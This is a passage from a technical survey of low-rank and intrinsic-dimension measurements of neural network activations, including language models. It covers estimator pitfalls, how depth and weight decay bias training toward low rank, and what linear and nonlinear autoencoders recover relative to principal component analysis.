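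A direction can have high variance without affecting the answer, for example if movement along it raises or lowers the scores of all four options equally. The readout matrix can also magnify a low-variance direction enough that it determines the answer.

The experiment by Li and colleagues supports the claim that the fifty strongest directions are neither sufficient nor necessary for this task. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that language understanding requires the entire spectrum, because the models in the table have thousands of other directions, many of which could be redundant. Keeping 500 directions, or removing the weakest thousand, would help settle whether they are.

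Still, the result is a serious problem for calling a representation low-rank based on concentrated variance, because the discarded part may be small in squared error and still matter to the network. The low-rank description fits the attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B better, since the strongest 39% of their directions recover nearly all the loss.

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) found a similar mismatch when they used the activations of language models to predict brain recordings from people who were listening to stories or watching a film. They first fitted a linear regression from all the activation dimensions to the recordings. They then took the strongest components of the predicted brain responses, traced them back to directions in the activations, and fitted a new regression using only those directions.

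Paris and Finn needed tens of directions in a language model's activations to predict brain activity with 99% of the best accuracy on held-out data, with an average of 20 for recordings made during a podcast. They generally needed hundreds when they chose directions by variance, so the directions that best predicted brain activity were not the ones with the most variance. Predicting brain activity is separate from what the model does with its activations, so this result doesn't show which directions the model itself uses.

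Lenses give another low count, but it is the rank of the correction that a lens adds to the original activation. Lombardo and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which a lens whose correction had a rank of only 3% to 6% of the width worked as well as an unrestricted one. The original activation still passes through at full rank, so this result is little evidence of how much of the activation the prediction uses.

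### Intrinsic dimension across layers

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are much lower than any of the spectral measures. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) studied image classifiers and found values orders of magnitude below the number of units in each layer. The estimates rose in the early layers and fell towards the output. In untrained networks, they stayed close to the dimension of the input in every layer. Networks trained on random labels didn't show this rise and fall either.

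Ansuini and colleagues could not reproduce the result with principal component analysis or in representations they had artificially made linear. They concluded that trained networks place data on low-dimensional but curved surfaces. The networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to be more accurate on new images, which is related to how classifiers collapse each class towards a point.

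Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied the TwoNN estimator to transformers trained without labels. They averaged the activations over all positions in a sequence, so that each protein or image became one point. In ESM-2, a family of protein sequence models, the estimated dimension peaked in the first third of the layers, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for much of the network, although the models' widths ranged from 480 to 2,560. In the last layers it rose again, almost to its value at the input.

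For iGPT, which predicts the next pixel of an image, the peaks were between 25 and 32, and the minimum that followed was about 22. The larger models then had a second, lower peak. Valeriani and colleagues found that the layers after the first peak were best for recognising related proteins or classifying images. They suggest that the network first expands the data, then compresses it into a more abstract form, and finally prepares it for reconstructing the missing or next part of the input.

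More recent studies report similarly low values in language models. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models and recorded the activation of the last token in each prompt. Their estimates were usually between 5 and 37, in models 768 to 4,096 dimensions wide. The estimate for the MLP output peaked in the middle of the network, while the estimate for the residual stream changed more gradually.

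Joshi and colleagues also applied the model's final readout to each layer to see how early the model favoured the right answer. On science questions, accuracy rose most sharply just after the peak in dimension. They treat this as a correlation and do not claim that compression causes the decision. Unlike Ansuini and colleagues, they found that the dimension of the last layer only weakly predicted accuracy, and the relationship disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

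*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension peaks at about 19 to 22 in six models with widths between 768 and 2,048, or 1% to 3% of the width. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) studies models more than 3,500 wide and also finds a peak in the middle layers, with estimates orders of magnitude below the width. Some of these models have a second peak near the last layer.

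Whether activations are low-dimensional therefore depends on the measure. The table shows approximate counts. The first two rows are for Llama-3.1-8B, which is 4,096 wide, and the third gives the range that Joshi and colleagues found across their 28 models, some of which are narrower.

| Measure | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2,500 | 3,700 | 3,600 | Attention outputs moderately low-rank, the others close to full rank |
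| Directions needed for 99% of the loss | 1,600 | 3,900 | 3,970 | Attention outputs compressible, the others hardly at all |
| Intrinsic dimension, from neighbour distances | not measured | 5 to 37 | 5 to 37 | Very low-dimensional |

Curvature could in principle account for the whole gap, but the estimators' bias towards low values in high-dimensional spaces may also contribute.

### Doubts about the intrinsic-dimension estimates

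Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the estimates do not track the true dimension at all. They first show that the underestimation grows drastically as the true dimension increases. Many researchers accept this bias and treat the estimates as lower bounds, assuming that a rise from one layer to the next still reflects a real increase.

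Schulte and Rügamer's main argument is against this assumption. Nearly every component of a neural network is a Lipschitz function, which means it cannot increase the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Such a function cannot turn a curve into a surface, so the true intrinsic dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer. The published estimates rise in the early layers, so they cannot be consistently biased estimates of the true value.

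In language models, this theorem applies to the activations at all positions taken together. Most of the language-model studies record only the last token, whose activation could gain dimensions as attention brings in information from earlier positions. Schulte and Rügamer cover this case with a second argument. A model with a finite vocabulary can receive only countably many finite texts, so its possible activations are isolated points with an intrinsic dimension of exactly zero. This is correct under the formal definition, but it makes the dimension zero at every layer of every language model, so a useful notion of dimension has to refer to a particular scale.

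An estimate of dimension at a given scale can rise without contradicting the theorem. Suppose we sample a thousand points from a ribbon ten metres long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide. The points are about a centimetre apart, which is much more than the ribbon's width, so an estimate based on their distances will be about 1. If a layer stretches the width to one metre, the estimate will rise to about 2. The ribbon was already a surface, and the layer has extended it in a direction that already existed.

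Schulte and Rügamer's measurements fit this interpretation. They ran 10,000 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. This pushes their ratios towards 1, so the estimators give a higher dimension. If the typical distances to the first and second neighbours are 1 and 2, TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to about 8.

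Schulte and Rügamer also compared the estimates with the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank computed from them. The two profiles had very similar shapes in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They therefore suggest that the rise and fall in intrinsic dimension mostly reflects how variance spreads over linear directions and then concentrates again. But Ansuini and colleagues found that linear methods miss the pattern. The results may differ partly because the two groups summarised the spectrum differently.

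The choice of text also affects the estimates. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 activations for nouns with 10,000 for prepositions in Qwen3-8B. The nouns had a clearly higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. The prepositions had the higher dimension when the sample contained 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples of each word.

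The reason is that activations for the same word in different contexts tend to lie close together. Osman and colleagues used GRIDE, an estimator that extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, and compared the distances to the 64th and 128th neighbours. In the original sample, each preposition had over 200 examples on average, so the 128 nearest neighbours of a point could all come from the same word. Each noun had about four examples, so nearly all the neighbours had to come from other nouns. The estimate for prepositions therefore described how one word varies with context, while the estimate for nouns described how nouns differ from one another.

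To test this explanation, the researchers built eleven datasets of 10,000 activations each, with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns. Suppose each noun has m examples and the estimator uses two neighbours, the farther of which is the k-th. The estimate should then start to change when k reaches m and finish changing when k reaches 2m, because by then even the nearer neighbour has to be a different word. The curves for six values of k, from 16 to 512, nearly coincided when plotted against k/m, and all rose in the predicted range. Seven other models showed the same pattern.

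Datasets with fewer nouns had the higher dimension below the transition and the lower dimension above it. The clustering weakened with depth. In early and middle layers, almost all of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours came from the same word, but in the last layers of the most varied datasets the share fell to 20–40%. A change in estimated dimension near the output can therefore come from words mixing together, even if the activations for each word keep the same shape.

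## Why training tends to lower the rank

Activations tend to use fewer directions for several reasons, even when training uses no class labels. The data, or the function to be learned, may itself be low-dimensional. When layers are stacked, gradient descent strengthens some directions long before others, and weight decay removes weak ones. Most of the theorems are about weights in linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers, so they apply only in part to transformers.

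### Low-dimensional data and targets

If the inputs to a linear layer are low-dimensional, its outputs are too, however wide the layer is. Each gradient step changes the weights by a sum of outer products of error signals and input vectors, so training adds nothing to the weights along directions that never occur in the inputs.

The inputs may also vary in every direction while the target function varies along only a few. Suppose a house's price depends only on two weighted sums of 20 measurements. A network that has learned this function could discard the other 18 directions in its first layer or keep them until a later one.

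The neural feature ansatz is a hypothesis about which of these happens. It concerns a matrix G, the average gradient outer product. To compute G, we take the gradient of the output with respect to the input at each data point, multiply it by its own transpose, and average over the data. Directions that don't affect the output contribute nothing to G. According to the ansatz, the first-layer weights W₁ satisfy

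W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G^α

for some positive power α. If so, W₁ has the same rank as G, and the first layer discards every direction that the learned function ignores.

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that α = 1/L for linear networks with L layers. The proof assumes infinitesimally small training steps and "balanced" starting weights, meaning that neighbouring layers have matching singular values and directions. With weight decay, the result holds in the limit from any starting weights. For example, suppose a three-layer network learns to output 8x₁ and x₂ from 20 inputs. G has 64 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its cube root has 4 and 1. The first layer therefore doubles x₁, keeps x₂ and drops the other 18 inputs. Each later layer doubles x₁ again, which gives the factor of 8.

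The ansatz can fail in nonlinear networks. Tansley and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). A small network can represent this function exactly with W₁ᵀW₁ equal to the identity matrix, but no power of G is proportional to the identity. W₁ᵀW₁ and G still both have rank two, so their ranks match even though the proportionality fails.

They also trained ReLU networks with two to five layers on a target that varied along 5 of 20 input directions. The singular values of W₁ reflected the target's low rank at every depth, and did so more accurately with 8,192 data points than with 2,048.

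### Gradient descent on stacked linear layers

A stack of N linear layers computes a single matrix, the product W = W_N…W₁. Extra layers don't let the network represent any new functions, but they change the path that training takes. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive how fast each singular value σ of the product grows:

dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g

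Here g measures how much the loss would fall if σ increased slightly. The equation assumes infinitesimally small steps and balanced starting weights. Weights that start close to zero are approximately balanced.

The factor σ^(2 − 2/N) makes large singular values grow faster than small ones with the same g. The table shows the speed for g = 1, then compares two singular values that both start at 0.01. The second has half the g of the first throughout, and the last column gives the second's size when the first reaches 1.

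| Layers | Speed at σ = 1 | Speed at σ = 0.01 | Ratio of speeds | Second value when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0065 | 464 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.004 | 1,000 | 0.033 |

With one layer, the second value reaches about half the size of the first. With four layers, it reaches about a thirtieth.

A network with two layers of one number each, a and b, shows where the advantage comes from. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so when both are small, both grow slowly. If a = b, the product w = ab grows at a rate of (a² + b²)g = 2wg, which is the equation for N = 2.

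Arora and colleagues tested the effect by training products of two, three and four matrices to fill in the missing entries of 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10. When few entries were known, products of three and four matrices recovered the missing entries much more accurately than products of two. As predicted, singular values barely moved at first and then grew quickly, and the transition was sharper when the product had more matrices.

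If the data determine every entry of W, all the singular values eventually reach their targets, including those that start slowly, and depth mainly changes the order in which they do so. The final matrix has low rank when the network can fit the data before the small values have grown, or when training stops early.

The size of the starting weights also affects the rank. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) examines a simplified model of a deep classifier with 16 classes. The effective rank of the model's average outputs fell as the number of layers increased, and rose when training started from larger weights.

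Transformers differ from these stacks because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A linear version of such a layer multiplies its input by I + W, where I is the identity matrix. If W starts small, every singular value of the whole product starts near 1, so the product scales all directions about equally when training begins. This may be one reason the residual stream stays close to full rank in most language models measured so far.

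### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. In its simplest form, this is the same as adding (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength.

This penalty shrinks the singular values of a single matrix without setting any to zero, but it can set the small singular values of a product of two matrices to zero. Suppose two nonnegative numbers a and b must have the product s. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, (a² + b²)/2 is at least ab = s, and it equals s only when a = b = √s. For s = 4, the factors 2 and 2 give 4, while 4 and 1 give 8.5. The same argument applies to each singular value of a matrix product, so the lowest possible penalty for a given product is λ times the sum of its singular values. This sum is called the nuclear norm.

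*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that the two penalties lead to the same local minima, provided the inner dimension of the product limits its rank in both cases. It also shows that the gap between the penalties shrinks exponentially during training with very small steps, so the effect begins long before training converges.

The derivation is for a linear network trained with squared error on whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With λ = 0.4, the formulas give the following singular values.

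| Value that fits the data best | One matrix, s/(1 + λ) | Product of two, s − λ or zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.6 |

The single matrix keeps rank five while the product falls to rank three, because a squared penalty weakens as a value approaches zero, whereas a penalty on the value itself stays equally strong.

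*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) explains that with L layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given matrix is L Σ s^(2/L), where s ranges over the matrix's singular values. A singular value of 0.01 adds 1% as much to this sum as a singular value of 1 with two layers, 10% as much with four and 40% as much with ten. As L grows, Σ s^(2/L) approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank.

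Using more than two layers also makes training less predictable. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) notes that the penalty on the product is convex for two layers but not for more. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) adds that local minima of different ranks can then exist, and that the zero matrix is always a local minimum. Training can therefore settle on a rank that is too low for the task.

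The two-layer result applies directly to parts of a transformer. In an attention head, the value matrix, which computes the vectors to be mixed, and the head's part of the output projection matrix form a product with no nonlinearity between them. The query and key matrices, which determine how much weight each position gets, also form a product. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters, varying the weight decay only on the attention layers. Stronger decay reduced the rank of both products, measured as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum.

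With decay on the MLP weights at 0.25, a moderate decay of 0.1 on attention gave the model its lowest perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Perplexity was 11.52 at that setting, 11.63 with no decay on attention, and 11.58 with 0.25. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the sum of singular values nearly matched the squared-weight penalty, as the theory predicts. This is consistent with weight decay having lowered the rank, but there was no version trained without it for comparison.

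An MLP layer has a nonlinearity between its two matrices, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Weight decay might therefore help explain why attention outputs usually have lower rank than MLP outputs. However, the experiments measured the rank of weights within each head, and many low-rank heads can still together span the whole space.

### Nonlinear networks

Some results for linear networks carry over to nonlinear ones in a weaker form. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) uses a definition of rank extended to nonlinear functions and shows that weight decay in infinitely deep networks favours low-rank functions. Its results also suggest that the bias extends to large finite depths. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023) shows that in networks with several linear layers followed by one ReLU layer, weight decay favours functions that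 vary along few input directions, like the house price above.

Some of these effects may require linear layers. Jing, Zbontar and LeCun (*Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder*, 2020) lowered the rank of an autoencoder's code by adding linear layers, but the effect disappeared when they put nonlinearities between those layers.

In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) drew 4,096 random sets of weights for networks with 1 to 16 layers, each 32 units wide, and passed 256 random inputs through each network. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of final hidden activations and measured the effective rank of the resulting matrix from its singular values. The effective rank was lower in deeper networks, both linear and ReLU, before any training.

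Deeper networks still had lower-rank activations after training to near-zero error, with every nonlinearity tested. In linear networks, the pattern held for several optimisers, including an evolutionary search and a random search that kept the best of 100,000 networks. Huh and colleagues therefore conjecture that low-rank solutions occupy a larger share of the possible weights in deeper networks, so most search methods are likely to find one.

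Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average activation, which can be large in ReLU networks and make the rank look low. Using correlations instead gave consistent results, but the size of the effect may depend on this choice.

Huh and colleagues also replaced each layer of a small image classifier with a product of four linear layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, rose from 57.0% to 63.5%, although the network could not represent any new functions. Low rank may not be the main reason, since directly penalising effective rank raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the gain shrank from 1.8 points in an 8-layer network to 0.4 in an 18-layer one, and 34-layer networks became less accurate.

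### Low-rank training dynamics

In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) study a nonlinear two-layer MLP with d inputs and K outputs, where K is less than d/2. They prove that each training step changes the first-layer weights mainly within a block that involves 2K input directions. The initial weights and first gradient determine this block. Changes outside it are not zero, but the theorem bounds them at every step.

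A network with K outputs can backpropagate at most K independent error signals. In a linear network, this limits the first-layer gradient to rank K. A smooth nonlinearity has almost the same slope for all small inputs, so a network with small initial weights behaves nearly like a linear one. This doesn't hold for ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero however small the weights are. In the experiments, ReLU networks changed noticeably more outside the main directions than networks with smooth nonlinearities.

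The proof requires whitened inputs, squared error, gradient descent on the full dataset, a fixed second layer, and first-layer weights that start as a small multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Xu and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions in experiments. In four-layer networks trained with cross-entropy loss on inputs that were not whitened, the predicted blocks still accounted for most of the change in the weights, though less of it with the optimisers Adam and Muon.

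They then built a narrower network that started in the predicted directions, though training could move it away from them. For Fashion MNIST, a set of 784-pixel clothing images in 10 classes, all but the last hidden layer were 20 units wide instead of 784. The narrower network nearly matched the full one in loss and accuracy, while a network of the same size that started from 20 random directions got stuck at a clearly worse solution. On the final layers of a larger image classifier, with the rest of the network frozen, the narrower version was about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the full one.

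The condition on K rules out a direct application to language models. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, and its vocabulary is usually far larger than the width of its layers, so a limit of 2K directions would not restrict the activations.

### From weights to activations

Low-rank changes to the weights don't guarantee low-rank activations, because they are added to the initial weights. Suppose a layer receives 64 whitened inputs and training increases only 8 of its 64 singular values, which is a rank-8 change. If all 64 start at 0.01 and the eight rise to 1, the outputs have a participation ratio of about 8. If all 64 start at 1 and the eight rise to 2, the ratio is about 42. A nonlinearity after the layer could raise the rank further.

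Balzano and colleagues write that the theory of how low rank emerges is "almost entirely limited" to deep linear networks, although low-rank structure also appears in experiments on nonlinear ones. In one experiment that measured activations directly, they trained networks with 60% dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. The last layer's activations gradually became low-rank in a linear network, an MLP and a convolutional image classifier.

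## What a linear autoencoder recovers

A linear autoencoder is a bottleneck autoencoder without nonlinear functions. Its code is z = Ex and its reconstruction is x̂ = Dz, where x has d entries and z has only k. With squared error as the loss, principal component analysis gives the best possible reconstruction. The covariance matrix alone therefore determines what a linear autoencoder can reconstruct, so the linear case is a useful baseline for nonlinear and sparse autoencoders.

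Many autoencoders also add a learned offset in each layer. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, show that this has the same effect as centring the data, so we can assume centred data and leave out the offsets.

### Why the reconstruction is a projection

Each reconstruction is a weighted sum of the k decoder directions, so all reconstructions lie in one flat subspace with at most k dimensions. We can find the best subspace in four steps:

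1. Fix the decoder. The point in its subspace closest to x is the orthogonal projection of x, and a linear encoder can produce exactly this point.
2. The error is then at right angles to the reconstruction. By Pythagoras, the average squared error equals the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace, so the best subspace is the one that contains the most variance.
3. Let wᵢ be the squared length of the i-th principal component's projection onto the subspace. The variance inside the subspace is the sum of the components' variances, each multiplied by its wᵢ. Every wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k.
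4. This sum is largest when the k strongest components have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0. The best subspace therefore contains the top k components.

In the first section's example, the variances were 36, 9 and 0.09. An autoencoder with two latents has an average squared error of at least 0.09 on those points, and one with a single latent has an error of at least 9.09.

The Eckart–Young theorem on best low-rank approximation from the first section gives the same result, because the table of reconstructions has rank at most k. If the k-th and (k+1)-th variances differ, the best reconstruction is unique. The data need not be Gaussian.

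*Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition* (Bourlard and Kamp, 1988) derives the optimal weights from the singular value decomposition and shows that nonlinear functions in the hidden layer don't reduce the reconstruction error. With a linear decoder, the reconstructions still lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, and projection onto the top k components already gives the lowest error any such subspace allows.

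### Saddle points

The proof identifies the best solution but doesn't show that training will find it. The loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the loss has no local minima other than the global one. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which some small change to the weights lowers the error.

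If the decoder directions are linearly independent and the variances are all different, each of these points corresponds to a choice of k components, and the error is the total variance of the components left out. The table shows the three choices for the example with two latents. The last column applies a formula from Kunin and colleagues that counts the pairs where a stronger component is missing and a weaker one is present.

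| Components kept | Average squared error | Independent ways to lower the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 36 | 2 |

At the second point, tilting the decoder slightly from component 3 towards component 2 lowers the error. Baldi notes that saddles with lower error are harder to escape because fewer directions lower the error further.

The absence of other local minima also doesn't limit how long training takes. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky, 2026) studies networks whose decoder is the transpose of the encoder, in the limit where the input dimension, number of latents and dataset size all become large. For some starting weights, training remained trapped away from the principal-component solution.

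### The subspace without the components

Even a perfectly trained linear autoencoder may have latents that don't match the principal components. Suppose the two strongest components, v₁ and v₂, have variances of 4 and 1, and a data point has coordinates a and b along them. A perfectly trained autoencoder with two latents outputs av₁ + bv₂, as every autoencoder in this table does.

| Latents | Decoder directions | Variances of the latents | Correlation | Sum of squared weights |
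|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | v₁, v₂ | 4, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2 | (v₁ + v₂)/√2, (v₁ − v₂)/√2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| a + b, b | v₁, v₂ − v₁ | 5, 1 | 0.45 | 6 |
| a/2, b | 2v₁, v₂ | 1, 1 | 0 | 6.25 |

We can multiply the code by any invertible k × k matrix C and the decoder by its inverse without changing the reconstruction, because DC⁻¹CE = DE. Every row therefore has the same loss. Someone who saw only the latents in the second row might conclude that the data has two equally strong, correlated factors, when it has one strong direction and one weak direction that are uncorrelated.

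Baldi and Hornik expected training to produce a matrix C that looked rather "random". They thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the link with principal components, and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units.

The components are easy to recover afterwards by applying principal component analysis to the reconstructions. Chen describes how a QR decomposition makes the decoder directions perpendicular while keeping the subspace the same, but the resulting directions can still be mixtures of components, as in the second row.

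Noise in training favours some of these equivalent solutions. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) analyses training on small random batches after the network has found the right subspace. The remaining error is then at right angles to every decoder direction, so the encoder's gradient is exactly zero on every batch. The decoder's gradient is zero only on average, and its fluctuations slowly enlarge the decoder weights while the encoder weights shrink to compensate.

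For Gaussian data, the decoder weights grow along each component at a rate that depends on that component's variance multiplied by the total variance outside the subspace. Growth stops when the loss surface becomes too steep for the step size. Larger decoder weights go with smaller latent values, so the size of a latent depends partly on how long training has run.

### How L2 regularisation changes the solution

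L2 regularisation is the squared-weight penalty from the previous section, here with a factor of λ instead of λ/2. In the table above, the first two rows tie for the lowest sum, so the penalty rules out the last two but cannot distinguish between the first two. Kunin and colleagues prove that, in general, the penalty makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder wherever the gradient is zero, leaving only rotations and reflections of the code undetermined.

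The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction. Consider one principal direction, and let s be the matching singular value of the centred activation matrix. If the encoder multiplies by e along this direction and the decoder by f, the reconstruction keeps a fraction p = ef. The cheapest way to obtain p is to set e = f = √p, which costs 2λp, so the loss along this direction is

s²(1 − p)² + 2λp

The minimum is at p = 1 − λ/s² if this is positive, and at p = 0 otherwise. For λ = 2 and squared singular values of 4 and 1, the results are:

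| s² | 1 − λ/s² | Fraction kept | Loss at the minimum | Loss with perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The autoencoder has two latents but reconstructs only one direction, at half its original size. Weight decay had the same effect on products of two matrices in the previous section. A strong penalty can therefore make a code look lower-dimensional than the data.

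The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the loss. Kunin and colleagues sum the squared errors over all inputs, so s² grows with the size of the dataset. If the loss is an average instead, λ has to be compared with the variance along each direction.

Kunin and colleagues tested the formula by training linear autoencoders with ten latents on synthetic data with singular values from 1 to 20. The trained networks shrank each direction by the predicted amount for many values of λ.

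### Recovering and ordering the components

Because the penalty shrinks the directions unequally, the principal components can be read from the trained weights. With λ = 0.5 in the same example, the fractions are 0.875 and 0.5. The encoder and decoder share the shrinkage equally, so the decoder scales the two directions by the square roots of these fractions, 0.94 and 0.71. These are the decoder's singular values however the code is rotated, and its left singular vectors are the principal components. Without the penalty, the decoder's singular values depend on the arbitrary matrix C, and its left singular vectors can be any perpendicular directions in the subspace.

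Plaut (2018) found this method before anyone had correctly explained it, in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*. Plaut trained an autoencoder with 16 latents on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The decoder directions did not resemble the principal components, but the decoder's left singular vectors matched them closely, apart from their signs.

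Plaut first presented the result as a theorem that held without regularisation. Kunin and colleagues found in the code that the training had used an L2 penalty, and their own theorem shows that the method works because of this penalty. Plaut withdrew the proof, and the current version of the paper states the result as a hypothesis.

The method can be useful when the data is too large for standard algorithms. Plaut also applied it to bird photographs with 196,608 values each, whose full covariance matrix would have nearly 39 billion entries.

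Penalising each latent by a different amount can remove the remaining freedom to rotate. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) prove in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* that if the penalties increase from each latent to the next and are all smaller than the k-th variance, the first latent learns the first component, the second learns the second, and so on. The least penalised latent learns the strongest component because that gives the lowest total loss.

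However, the advantage of the correct order can be tiny. Take variances of 4 and 1, penalties of 0.1 and 0.2, and a loss averaged over the data. The lowest loss is 0.558 with the components in the right order, 0.580 with the order reversed, and 1.198 with the weaker component left out. Finding the subspace therefore lowers the loss a lot, while lining up the latents within it lowers the loss very little.

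Bao and colleagues describe the loss surface as a narrow, nearly circular valley. Gradient descent reaches the valley quickly but moves slowly along it, because the steep sides require a small step size. They derive a lower bound on the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature at the solution, assuming the best possible choice of penalties. For ten latents and top variances of 10, 9, …, 1, the bound is 583. For twenty latents and variances of 20, 19, …, 1, it is 6,173.

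The experiments showed the same problem. On MNIST with 20 latents, the reconstruction error fell quickly, but the networks with unequal penalties approached the components slowly under gradient descent with momentum. On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions, networks with large codes did not come close to the components within 50,000 passes through the data. The loss could therefore level off while a network was still far from the components.

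Alignment became much faster when each update included an extra term that rotates the code without changing the reconstruction. So the slow convergence is a weakness of these penalties, and gradient-based training can avoid it. *PCAE* (2026) points out that such penalties do not extend to nonlinear autoencoders.

### Rank as evidence about the data

A linear autoencoder with k latents produces reconstructions of rank at most k for any data, so their low rank is not evidence that the activations are low-rank.

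The evidence is how fast the error falls as k grows. The table gives, for three spectra, the percentage of variance that the best linear autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The second spectrum is from the worked example in the section on measurement, and the third has 100 directions, each with half the variance of the one before.

| Variances | 1 latent | 10 latents | 50 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
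| 100 equal values | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| One value of 100 and a hundred of 1 | 50% | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| 100 values, each half the previous one | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

The last two spectra give the same error with one latent but clearly different errors with ten, so a result for a single k can be misleading.

This curve can be computed without training a series of linear autoencoders, because the smallest possible error with k latents is the sum of all but the k largest eigenvalues. The error should be measured on activations not used for fitting, since k latents can perfectly reconstruct any k + 1 training points. Baldi and Hornik note that the error for a new activation is its distance from the learned subspace.

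The equivalence also limits what the latents can reveal about the studied network. Without regularisation, training from a different starting point can produce different latents with exactly the same reconstructions, so a label attached to one latent may reflect the starting point rather than the network. The subspace is more stable, but squared error favours directions with high variance, which the network may not need, as in the SciQ test by Li and colleagues. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) shows that a linear autoencoder can also miss an informative direction with ordinary variance.

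## What nonlinear bottleneck autoencoders recover

A bottleneck autoencoder with a nonlinear encoder and decoder can output points on a curved surface instead of a flat subspace, so it can describe curved data with fewer latents than principal components. However, the number of latents it uses is a poor estimate of the data's dimension, so researchers have added constraints that make the code easier to interpret.

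### Coding a curve

The curve (cos t, sin t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t) from the section on measurement has one coordinate but a hundred equal eigenvalues. A linear autoencoder with two latents therefore misses 98% of the curve's variance, but a nonlinear one can reconstruct the curve perfectly. The encoder copies cos t and sin t, and the decoder computes the other 98 entries from them, starting with cos 2t = 2 cos² t − 1.

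One latent is not quite enough, because the curve is closed. Encoders are normally continuous, so a code that rises from 0 to 2π has to fall back to 0 over some short stretch, where the reconstructions are wrong. If t ran only from 0 to π, one latent would be enough.

*Learning the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Trajectories* (2026) estimates dimension by training autoencoders with wider and wider codes and finding the width at which the error stops falling. In one physics simulation described by 64 numbers, the trajectory was a closed loop, which an autoencoder reproduced with two latents. For a closed loop, this method gives 2, although the intrinsic dimension is 1.

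### Why code width is hard to interpret

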